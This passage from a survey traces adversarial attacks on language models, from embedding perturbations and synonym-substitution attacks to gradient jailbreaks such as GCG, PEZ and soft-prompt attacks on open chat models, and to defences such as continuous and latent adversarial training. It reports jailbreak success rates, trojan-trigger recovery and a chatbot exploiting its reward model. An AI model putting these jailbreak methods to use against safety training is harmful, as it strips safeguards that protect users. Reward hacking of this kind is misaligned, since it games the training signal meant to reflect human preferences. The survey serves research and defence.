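| HotpotQA | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CSQA | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |

FreeLB improved accuracy on clean text in all four tasks, but improved accuracy under attack in only two. On CSQA, the model trained with FreeLB scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing when attacked. Higher clean accuracy therefore did not indicate protection against attacks. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the difference between the continuous perturbations used in training and the token swaps used in the attack.

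Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The undefended model did better on HotpotQA under attack than without it, which should not happen if the attack was effective and used the same questions. On FEVER, FreeLB's accuracy and the attack's success rate add up to 110%, although each answer should count towards only one of them. FreeLB's gains in clean accuracy of 25 points on FEVER and 30 on SIQA are many times larger than its gains on BERT and RoBERTa. The undefended model may have learned those tasks poorly, in which case part of the apparent protection comes from better training.

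Another single defence did better than FreeLB in these tests without using adversarial training. It removes the dominant direction from the model's internal vectors for each text, and it kept accuracy under attack between 70.5% and 76.3% on all four tasks.

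## Why were embedding perturbations dismissed as unrealistic, and were the reasons sound?

The standard reasons for dismissing embedding perturbations as a threat come from Miyato and colleagues, who introduced training on them in 2016. They wrote that a perturbed embedding matches no word and that an attacker "presumably does not have access to the word embedding layer". They therefore offered their method only as a way to make classifiers more accurate, "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". Other researchers added that the distance between two vectors doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed, so a small perturbation may still turn praise into criticism.

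Anyone can check geometrically that a perturbed embedding has no matching word. The claim that attackers lack access is an assumption about how people deploy models, as the word "presumably" suggests. The point about distance is largely true, but it is an objection only if the attacker has to preserve the meaning.

### When text is the only way in

The objection that a perturbed embedding matches no word depends on the objection that attackers can submit only text. Attackers who could submit vectors directly wouldn't need a matching word.

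The argument is sound wherever input arrives as text. The rounding experiments support it, since small perturbations mostly disappeared when real words replaced the vectors. It also holds for attackers who know the model's weights, as in HotFlip, which uses the gradients but changes only the text. Such attackers are realistic, because if a company runs a public model behind a web form, anyone can compute an attack on a downloaded copy and type in the result.

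Miyato and colleagues were right that text attackers could not use their perturbations, because attackers can't submit perturbed vectors. But they were too modest about what training on those vectors could do. It can give partial protection against swapped words, as FreeLB later did.

Sato and colleagues repeated the disclaimer in 2018 but named a different main drawback. Researchers often build adversarial examples to learn what a model responds to, and they learn little from a list of numbers that matches no word. This complaint is fair regardless of who has the model's weights, but it concerns how useful perturbations are for research, not whether an attacker could use them.

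### How the definition of a text attack narrowed

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of an attacker who faces those rules. At the time, there was no obvious example for embedding perturbations. A year later, Zhang and colleagues held in a survey that a practical text attack has to be hard to notice and has to preserve grammar and meaning. They accepted texts that didn't meet these requirements only if the purpose was to make a model more robust, so by their standard perturbed embeddings were acceptable in training but not in practical attacks.

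Michel and colleagues turned the demand for meaning into a measurement in 2019. They worked on translation, and by their criterion an attack should leave the meaning of the original sentence intact but ruin the meaning of its translation. Without the first half, they noted, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid alteration of "he's very adversarial". Let $s$ be a similarity score between 0 and 1, $x$ the original sentence and $\hat{x}$ the altered one. Let $y$ be a correct translation of $x$, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the model's translations of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The success of an attack is then

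$$\mathcal{S} = s(x, \hat{x}) + \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}$$

where the second term counts as zero if the translation did not get worse. A value above 1 means that the attack damaged the translation more than it damaged the source.

The French attacks described earlier compare differently on this measure. Unrestricted word swaps score 0.999 and scrambled spellings 1.10, but swaps restricted to the ten nearest words score only 0.93. The restriction weakened the attack more than it preserved the sentence's meaning. The similarity score, chrF, may favour misspellings over synonyms. But on a score that accounts for synonyms, scrambled French sentences were still closer to the originals than those with nearest-word swaps, while the reverse was true for Czech and German.

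Michel and colleagues chose chrF because it correlated best with human ratings of 900 pairs of French sentences, on a scale from 0 ("completely different" or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning and well formed). The correlation was only 0.59, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. According to *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), other researchers later adapted the framework to new tasks and used its scores as rewards for networks that learn to attack.

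Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed a general definition in which an adversarial example must achieve the attacker's goal and satisfy a set of constraints. They sorted the constraints into four kinds and illustrated each with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What the altered text must do | Alteration that breaks it |
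|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Keep the meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | Add no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Keep most of the characters | Shall I conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Look unaltered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Morris and colleagues did not require every attack to pass all four tests. A plagiarist trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it, and don't care as long as the meaning survives. Each test compares two texts, so none can be applied to an embedding perturbation. The definition therefore excludes embedding perturbations regardless of whether anyone could carry them out.

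### Synonym attacks under the same test

Black-box synonym attacks seemed to avoid every objection to embedding perturbations, because they produce real text, need only the model's outputs, and replace words with others of similar meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give.

Morris and colleagues tested this claim on TextFooler and on GeneticAttack, which searches for combinations of synonyms by imitating evolution. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and set 4 as the lowest acceptable average. TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that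 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

They then tightened TextFooler's rules. The original accepted a replacement if the cosine similarity between the two word vectors was at least 0.5. The stricter version required 0.9, along with a sentence similarity of 0.98 and no new errors according to the grammar checker.

| Reviews | Meaning score, original rules | Meaning score, stricter rules | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules |
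|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on replacements that readers did not accept. The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing only that limit raised success on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%. TextFooler had also seemed more effective than GeneticAttack because its rules were looser. Under the same rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

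Some genuine errors remained. Changing "skip the film" to "skip the films" in one review switched BERT's answer from negative to positive. The stricter rules may also exclude others, because they reject some replacements that people would accept.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher verdict. They showed people single replacements with a few words of context and counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed, compared with 13% for PWWS, which takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. If $q$ is this share and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that replace $i$ words, the share of attacks in which every replacement is valid is roughly

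$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, two replacements both pass only about 6% of the time. Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve the meaning, depending on the method. The formula treats replacements as independent, so it would understate the share of valid attacks if good replacements cluster in certain texts. Hauser and colleagues expected it to overstate that share, since readers are probably harder to satisfy when several words have changed.

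Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the lists of candidate words. PWWS replaced 26,600 words in a set of news stories. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the sense the story used, and 75% were synonyms in some other sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but WordNet also lists "urge", a synonym for a different sense of "recommend".

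Other methods did worse. Of 30 candidates from the embeddings that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and about one was a synonym in another sense. When BERT filled in a hidden word, the figures were 0.08 and 0.36. These counts are probably too strict, because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement and a program had to guess which sense each story used. Even so, most candidates in these "synonym" attacks were not synonyms.

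The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), recruited 378 people to judge short reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had changed it. The table gives the overall results and those for four of the attacks.

| Reviews | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
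|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Readers put 28.14% of the altered reviews in the other class. They also disagreed with the label of 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. With BAE, readers chose the original label only slightly more often than chance. The question about computers probably made participants more suspicious of every text, but they still suspected altered reviews almost three times as often as unaltered ones.

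TextFooler did much better here than in the study by Hauser and colleagues, who estimated that only about 4% of its successful attacks preserve the meaning. In this study, readers chose the original label for altered reviews almost as often as for unaltered ones. The two results are compatible, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. An attack only has to preserve the sentiment to show that a sentiment classifier has made a mistake.

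By that weaker standard, TextFooler and three of the other attacks mostly exposed real errors. Xu and colleagues had found a larger drop in 2020. Their readers saw the original sentiment in 86% of unaltered texts and 69% of TextFooler's, but the sample was only 50 texts from each group.

### Distance and meaning

The synonym attacks also relied on closeness between vectors, the same measure that counted against embedding perturbations. TextFooler takes its candidates from the nearest word vectors, then checks the result by comparing sentence vectors. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that such checks are automated because asking people is inefficient and expensive.

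When Chiang and Lee tested these checks, word similarity scored 0.63 at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong sense, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Sentence similarity was no better at detecting changes of meaning. It fell about as much when words were replaced with their opposites as when they were replaced with synonyms. Even after ten words in a news story were replaced with random common words, sentence similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower.

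The grammar checker also missed errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. The stricter version of TextFooler, which had passed this checker every time, often made the same kind of change.

So the objection about distance was correct, but it applied to the accepted attacks as well. It also doesn't hold equally for all word vectors, because training can change what distance measures. TextFooler's vectors come from a method that pushes opposites apart, and their similarity separated synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98.

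Adversarial training had a similar effect on Miyato and colleagues' embeddings. "Bad" moved away from "good", and the words nearest to "great" moved closer to it. After virtual adversarial training, "good", which is weaker praise, fell from third to 15th among the neighbours of "great". The distance between words now reflected how positive they were, which is the part of their meaning that matters for film reviews.

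In adversarial training, an altered input keeps its original label, so a change in meaning can make that label wrong. Barham and Feizi gave this as the reason for limiting the size of a perturbation, since a larger one might reverse the correct answer. Michel and colleagues measured the effect with real words. When they trained a French translation model only on sentences with unrestricted word swaps, its chrF score on clean text fell from 55.7 to 53.4. With scrambled spellings, which readers can usually decipher, the score was 55.6. Mixing clean sentences into the training data removed nearly all of the drop.

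Whether an attacker needs to preserve a text's message depends on the goal. A spammer or propagandist has to get a message past a filter and still have people understand it. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an altered fake-news story that fools a detector but refers to "Donald Hobo", which few readers would take seriously. Someone who only wants a harmful output from a model has no original message to preserve. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) sets no limit on the size of its embedding perturbations because it looks for the worst output a model can give.

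### When the attacker has the weights

The assumption that attackers can't access the embeddings fails when people can download the model. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the embeddings are in the model file, so anyone who has the file can change or bypass them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) explained that researchers had usually ignored embedding attacks because commercial services accept only text and perturbations don't transfer between models. It added that neither obstacle protects a model the attacker can run.

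For the classifiers of 2016, the old view is more reasonable than this argument suggests. An attacker who downloads a spam filter and feeds it perturbed embeddings fools only their own copy. To get spam into someone else's inbox, they still need text that fools the filter running there. Perturbing embeddings therefore helps only attackers who want the output of their own copy. They rarely have a use for a sentiment label obtained this way, but they may have one for the output of a model that writes text.

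Another argument for the old view is that anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model instead of perturbing its embeddings. Defending the embedding layer alone would therefore give little security, but that doesn't make the attack unrealistic. A perturbation needs only gradients for the input at hand, whereas retraining needs examples of the desired behaviour and usually more computation.

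Perturbations can also provide evidence that retraining can't. A retrained model that gives a forbidden answer may have learned it during retraining. If a perturbation produces the answer while the weights stay unchanged, the knowledge was more likely in the model already, although a freely optimised vector can carry some information of its own. *Soft Prompt Threats* proposes embedding attacks partly to test whether a model still holds knowledge that its developers tried to remove.

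## Which of these ideas passed into jailbreak research?

All of these ideas passed into jailbreak research in some form. From early 2023 to early 2024, researchers applied rounding, token flips, relaxation and free embedding perturbations to large language models, mostly chat models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. People wrote the first jailbreak prompts by hand, and gradient methods offered a way to find them automatically. In 2024, researchers revived training on perturbed embeddings as a defence.

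### From trainable vectors to prompts that people can type

Prompt tuning, which Lester and colleagues introduced in 2021, puts a few trainable vectors in front of a text's embeddings. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model does a task well, while the model's weights stay fixed. The trained vectors, called a soft prompt, resemble an embedding perturbation with a helpful purpose. They match no tokens, and nothing limits their size. Zhong and colleagues tested BERT's knowledge with five free vectors that worked the same way.

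Nobody can type a soft prompt, and it doesn't work on another model with different embeddings. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, therefore looked for prompts made of real tokens. Earlier work had shown that rounding a finished soft prompt to the nearest tokens badly damages its performance. Their method, PEZ, instead computes each gradient at the rounded tokens but applies it to the unrounded vectors, so short steps can add up, as in the attack of Yuan and colleagues. This technique came from work on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

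With PEZ's prompts, GPT-2 Large classified film reviews with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for a bare template and 93.4% for a soft prompt. Requiring real tokens thus lowered accuracy by about five points, similar to the drop Zhong and colleagues found when they compared AutoPrompt with free vectors. But it also let the prompts help other models. They raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, which is almost nine times as large as GPT-2 Large, from 58.7% to 72.4%. Wen and colleagues built PEZ as a tool for writing prompts, but they also showed that it could get around an image generator's list of banned words.

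### Old attacks on chat models

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested two existing attacks on models that write text. These were GBDA, which optimises a distribution over tokens, and ARCA, a newer relative of HotFlip that takes its gradient estimates at several tokens instead of one. Each attack could choose 30 tokens, and succeeded if the model then wrote a particular toxic word or phrase. The table shows the success rates when these tokens came after the user's question.

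| Model | Safety training | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | no | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | yes | 8% | 1% |

When the tokens came before the question, the ARCA attack succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna, an open chat model built on LLaMA. LLaMA had no safety training to explain such a low rate, so the attack must have been weak, and Vicuna's low figures are not good evidence that it is safe.

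Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems with known solutions. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely token, then ran each attack on the same problems. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to choose, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. When an attack misses most of the solutions that exist, its failure on a chat model is poor evidence that the model is safe.

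They also attacked chat models that accept pictures, in which a separate network converts the picture into vectors that the language model receives along with the text embeddings. PGD on the pixels made every model they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. Some input vectors could therefore defeat the safety training, although it was unclear whether any text could. They conjectured that a stronger text attack would succeed.

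### A better search and an easier goal

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the conjecture with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which it describes as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. GCG adds tokens to a harmful request and searches for ones that make the model likely to comply. Like AutoPrompt, it uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist swaps and then tests them on the model. In each round, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests swaps only there, while GCG tests swaps drawn from all positions.

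They compared GCG with earlier methods on Vicuna and on Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. In one test the model had to write an exact harmful text, while in the other it only had to make a reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request.

| Method | Vicuna, exact text | Vicuna, request | Llama 2, exact text | Llama 2, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
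| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

GCG and AutoPrompt tested the same number of candidates in each round, so the gap between their results comes from where in the prompt they looked for swaps. The gap is large when the model has to write an exact text. But AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, already succeeded on 95% of the requests to Vicuna, where ARCA had managed 8% a month earlier. Carlini and colleagues needed specific toxic words in the middle of a harmless conversation, while Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply. The second goal is easier because a model that begins to comply usually continues. Much of the apparent leap in mid-2023 therefore probably came from the easier goal, and only part of it from a better search.

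An evaluator who had relied on GBDA would have wrongly concluded that Llama 2 was safe, because GBDA never succeeded against it.

The texts GCG produced also worked on commercial models whose weights were secret. Zou and colleagues optimised several texts on open models and counted a request as a success if any of the texts worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, all models from 2023. The researchers suspected the rate on GPT-3.5 was so high because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

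Schwinn and colleagues found a similar overconfidence in an early defence that came with a mathematical guarantee. The defence used a second model to check every part of a prompt for harmful instructions, and the guarantee held only if the harmful instruction appeared in the prompt. They got around the defence by wording the instruction to look harmless. Certificates for synonym lists have the same limitation.

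*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that showed another weakness of GCG. The organisers had trained a model to produce certain harmful outputs in response to 1,000 secret triggers, and gave contestants most of the outputs without their triggers. Methods such as GCG could find texts that forced the outputs, but these were rarely the planted triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the triggers, about the same as sentences sampled at random from similar text. Many texts can produce the same output, and a gradient search finds whichever is easiest to reach.

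### Relaxation with fewer tokens in the mixture

GBDA's failure did not rule out relaxation. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, again gave every token a weight at each position, but they used PGD to adjust the weights. After each step, a projection makes the weights non-negative and makes them add up to 1. It also sets many of them to exactly zero, which GBDA's softmax never does. A further projection limits how evenly the remaining weight is spread, using the Gini index:

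$$1 - \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

The index is 0 for a single token, 0.42 for a 70/30 mixture of two tokens and 0.5 for an even mixture. In one example, the two projections narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10.

Given 60 seconds per prompt, this attack succeeded on 87% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. Its main advantage is speed, since it matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the computing time, partly because it attacked 25 prompts in parallel. Zou and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 4% for GBDA. Much of the difference may be because Geisler and colleagues tuned GBDA extensively and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

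Mixtures that fooled the model were still much easier to find than real prompts that did. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) describes the same problem with an attack that optimises embeddings directly, because its results don't convert into usable text.

### Perturbed embeddings against open models

Zou and colleagues called attacks through soft prompts "relatively trivial" but did not pursue them, because public chat services accept only text. In October 2023, Schwinn and colleagues used such attacks on models that anyone can download and run. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation. Their attack made the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 start complying every time, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. GCG had succeeded on 56% of requests to the same model.

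*Soft Prompt Threats* compares this kind of attack with fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. The researchers optimised one set of vectors on a quarter of a collection of harmful requests and tested it on the rest. The attack succeeded on 88.8% of the test requests after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90. Fine-tuning took 50 steps to reach 88.8% and used more memory. These rates count answers without refusal phrases, so they don't measure whether the answers were correct or useful.

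The researchers also asked 55 questions about Harry Potter to test for knowledge that a model was supposed to have forgotten. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly, while a version trained to forget the books answered 3.6%. The best attack raised the second model's score to 30.9%, but this counted a question as answered if any of several attempts was correct. Sampling 100 answers to each question without any attack raised it to 27.8%, so most of the hidden knowledge was accessible without perturbing the embeddings.

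### What attackers no longer had to preserve

| Idea | Before 2023 | Later form | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token flips | HotFlip, triggers, AutoPrompt | GCG (2023) | Swaps at all positions compete in each round |
| Relaxation | GBDA | PGD on relaxed prompts (2024) | Most token weights become exactly zero |
| Rounding | Nearest-word attacks | PEZ (2023) | Gradients come from real tokens, but updates go to unrounded vectors |
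| Free perturbation | Adversarial training, prompt tuning | Embedding attacks on open models (2023) | No size limit, and a harmful answer as the goal |

These technical changes are fairly small compared with the change in the problem itself. Zou and colleagues point out that attackers no longer have to keep edits small or preserve a text's meaning. No added text should make a chat model help with a harmful request, so an attacker can add gibberish and still demonstrate a failure. They suggest that this difference partly explains why nobody had built such attacks earlier. Fooling a classifier with gibberish shows little, and researchers may have assumed the same was true of language models.

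In 2019, Wallace and colleagues had already made GPT-2 write racist text by adding triggers to the input without changing the original text. Jailbreak research later attacked models trained to refuse, and aimed the attack at a specific answer.

Jailbreak research had a new measurement problem because a classifier's answer can be checked against a fixed correct label, but someone has to decide whether a page of generated text is harmful. Carlini and colleagues searched the output for toxic words. In one case that counted as a success, Vicuna swore at the user, said it was joking and offered to help. Earlier researchers had to ask whether an altered review still deserved its label, while jailbreak researchers have to ask whether an answer that isn't a refusal does any harm.

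### Adversarial training for chat models

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which trains a chat model on texts found by GCG. R2D2 made models more robust, but it was slow because GCG may run the model hundreds of thousands of times to find one text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) trains on perturbed embeddings instead, and cites FreeLB and SMART as precedents. This training needed 299 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2.

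Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. If $E(x)$ is the request's list of embeddings and $p_\theta$ the model's probability, the method looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i}\; \log p_\theta\big(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

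It then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

The first expectation makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. In practice, a cut-off keeps training from pushing either probability too far. The second expectation covers ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$.

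CAT uses the min-max scheme of Miyato and colleagues and FreeLB with a different adversary. Raising the loss on the correct answer, as FreeLB does, might only make a chat model give a wrong but harmless answer, so CAT looks for perturbations that lead to a particular harmful answer. It also sets a separate limit on how much each token can change, rather than one limit for the whole text.

The term for ordinary requests prevents the model from refusing everything, which would otherwise be an easy way to reduce the loss.

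A variant called CAPO works without ordinary requests. It compares the trained model with the original model $p_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Here $h$ measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal than the original did. The loss is lowest when $h$ equals the fixed value $1/(2\beta)$, so moving the model further from its original behaviour does not reduce it.

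Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers up to some point and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. In its basic form, the method solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

If $f_\theta$ only looks up embeddings, this is the same problem that FreeLB solves. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses PGD to perturb the residual stream, the vectors that each transformer layer reads and adds to. Like CAT, the method trains on prompts paired with both a harmless and a harmful answer. An earlier version by Casper and colleagues did not use a harmful answer as a target. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, that version sometimes helped a model forget triggers planted in its training data.

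| Method | What it perturbs | What the perturbation does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues, 2016 | Embeddings of a review | Raises the loss on the correct label | Accuracy |
| FreeLB, 2019 | Embeddings of a text | Raises the loss on the correct label | Accuracy |
| CAT and CAPO, 2024 | Embeddings of a harmful request | Makes a harmful answer likely | Resisting jailbreaks |
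| Latent adversarial training, 2024 | Vectors inside the network | Makes a harmful answer likely | Removing harmful behaviour |

### How well continuous training works

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, then attacked them with GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) and PAIR (which rewrites prompts with a second language model). CAT and CAPO made the models much more robust to all three attacks, and in the best cases no attack succeeded. To save computing time, the team tested only 40 harmful requests, so even when no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 7% at the 95% confidence level.

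They also found a flaw in earlier evaluations, which had tested safety with the formatting that marks a chat but usefulness without it. When both tests used the formatting, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer of these harmless requests.

To give this protection, the training must have made the models refuse more reliably on inputs outside the region it searched, as FAT seems to have done for classifiers. GCG's prompts lie outside that region because GCG adds tokens, and perturbing the original tokens can't make a prompt longer. The perturbation also moved each embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, which is probably too little to reach another token.

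Fu and Wang (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a simplified transformer that receives several solved examples of a linear equation, some of which an attacker can alter, followed by a new case to solve. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under attack, and this limit falls as the perturbations used in training grow.

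The proof leaves out the main difficulty with text, which is that tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. The simplified model's inputs are lists of real numbers, and a matrix $W^E$ converts each input $x$ into an embedding $W^E x$, so a small change to the input causes a small change to the embedding. Lowering the upper limit on the error also doesn't guarantee a lower error. The result makes it more plausible that training on embeddings protects against altered inputs, but it doesn't explain protection against added tokens.

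The limit depends on the singular values of $W^E$, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and is lowest when none of them is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values of a chat model's embedding matrix. In tests with six models and six attacks, the penalty gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness than CAT.

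FreeLB usually improved accuracy on ordinary text, but *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that continuous training tends to make chat models somewhat less useful. It reports the same drawback for MixAT, a 2025 method that combines perturbed embeddings with reworded harmful prompts. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) instead trains a small model to reconstruct its prompt from the gradients at the embeddings, to make it more robust to GCG.

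### Flips in search engines and reward models

HotFlip itself is still in use, mostly against models that score texts. Tamber and colleagues studied retrievers, which find passages whose vectors are close to that of a query; rerankers, which read the query and a passage together; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer gets the highest score. These attacks again have a fixed correct answer, which jailbreak research had given up, although enough swaps could in principle make a passage relevant.

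They trained the models in several ways, then attacked them with up to 512 rounds of flips. The first two columns of figures give the average number of flips an attack needed, with failures counted as 512. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score.

| Training | Flips needed, reranker | Flips needed, reward model | Inserted sentence raised score, reranker |
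|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 94 | 21.1% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 76 | 123 | 20.1% |
| HotFlip's flips | 178 | 258 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 142 | 0.2% |
| Combination | 151 | 272 | 0.3% |

The combination also included simple edits to characters and words. Training on perturbed embeddings gave some protection against flips, and training on real flips gave much more, as Ebrahimi and colleagues had found in 2017. Neither helped much against inserted sentences. Retrievers remained easy to attack. Flips succeeded every time after every kind of training, and the combination only raised the average number needed from 16 to 24.

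Perturbing embeddings also improved some models' performance on ordinary text, which was the benefit Miyato and colleagues had originally wanted. With a single gradient step, the average score rose from 57.0 to 58.1 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.2 for rerankers, but stayed at 63.3 for reward models.

Tamber and colleagues used large search budgets because smaller ones made the models look more robust than they were. With the full budget, flips still succeeded 65% of the time against the reward model with combined training, compared with 95% after ordinary training.

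A chatbot can in effect attack its reward model during training, because it is trained to get high scores and can learn to get them by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had received the combined training at high strength. In one comparison, a language model acting as judge preferred the second chatbot's answers 45.8% of the time and the first's 38.9%, with the rest ties. The gain is modest, and it is unclear how much of it came from perturbed embeddings or flips, because the training combined four methods.
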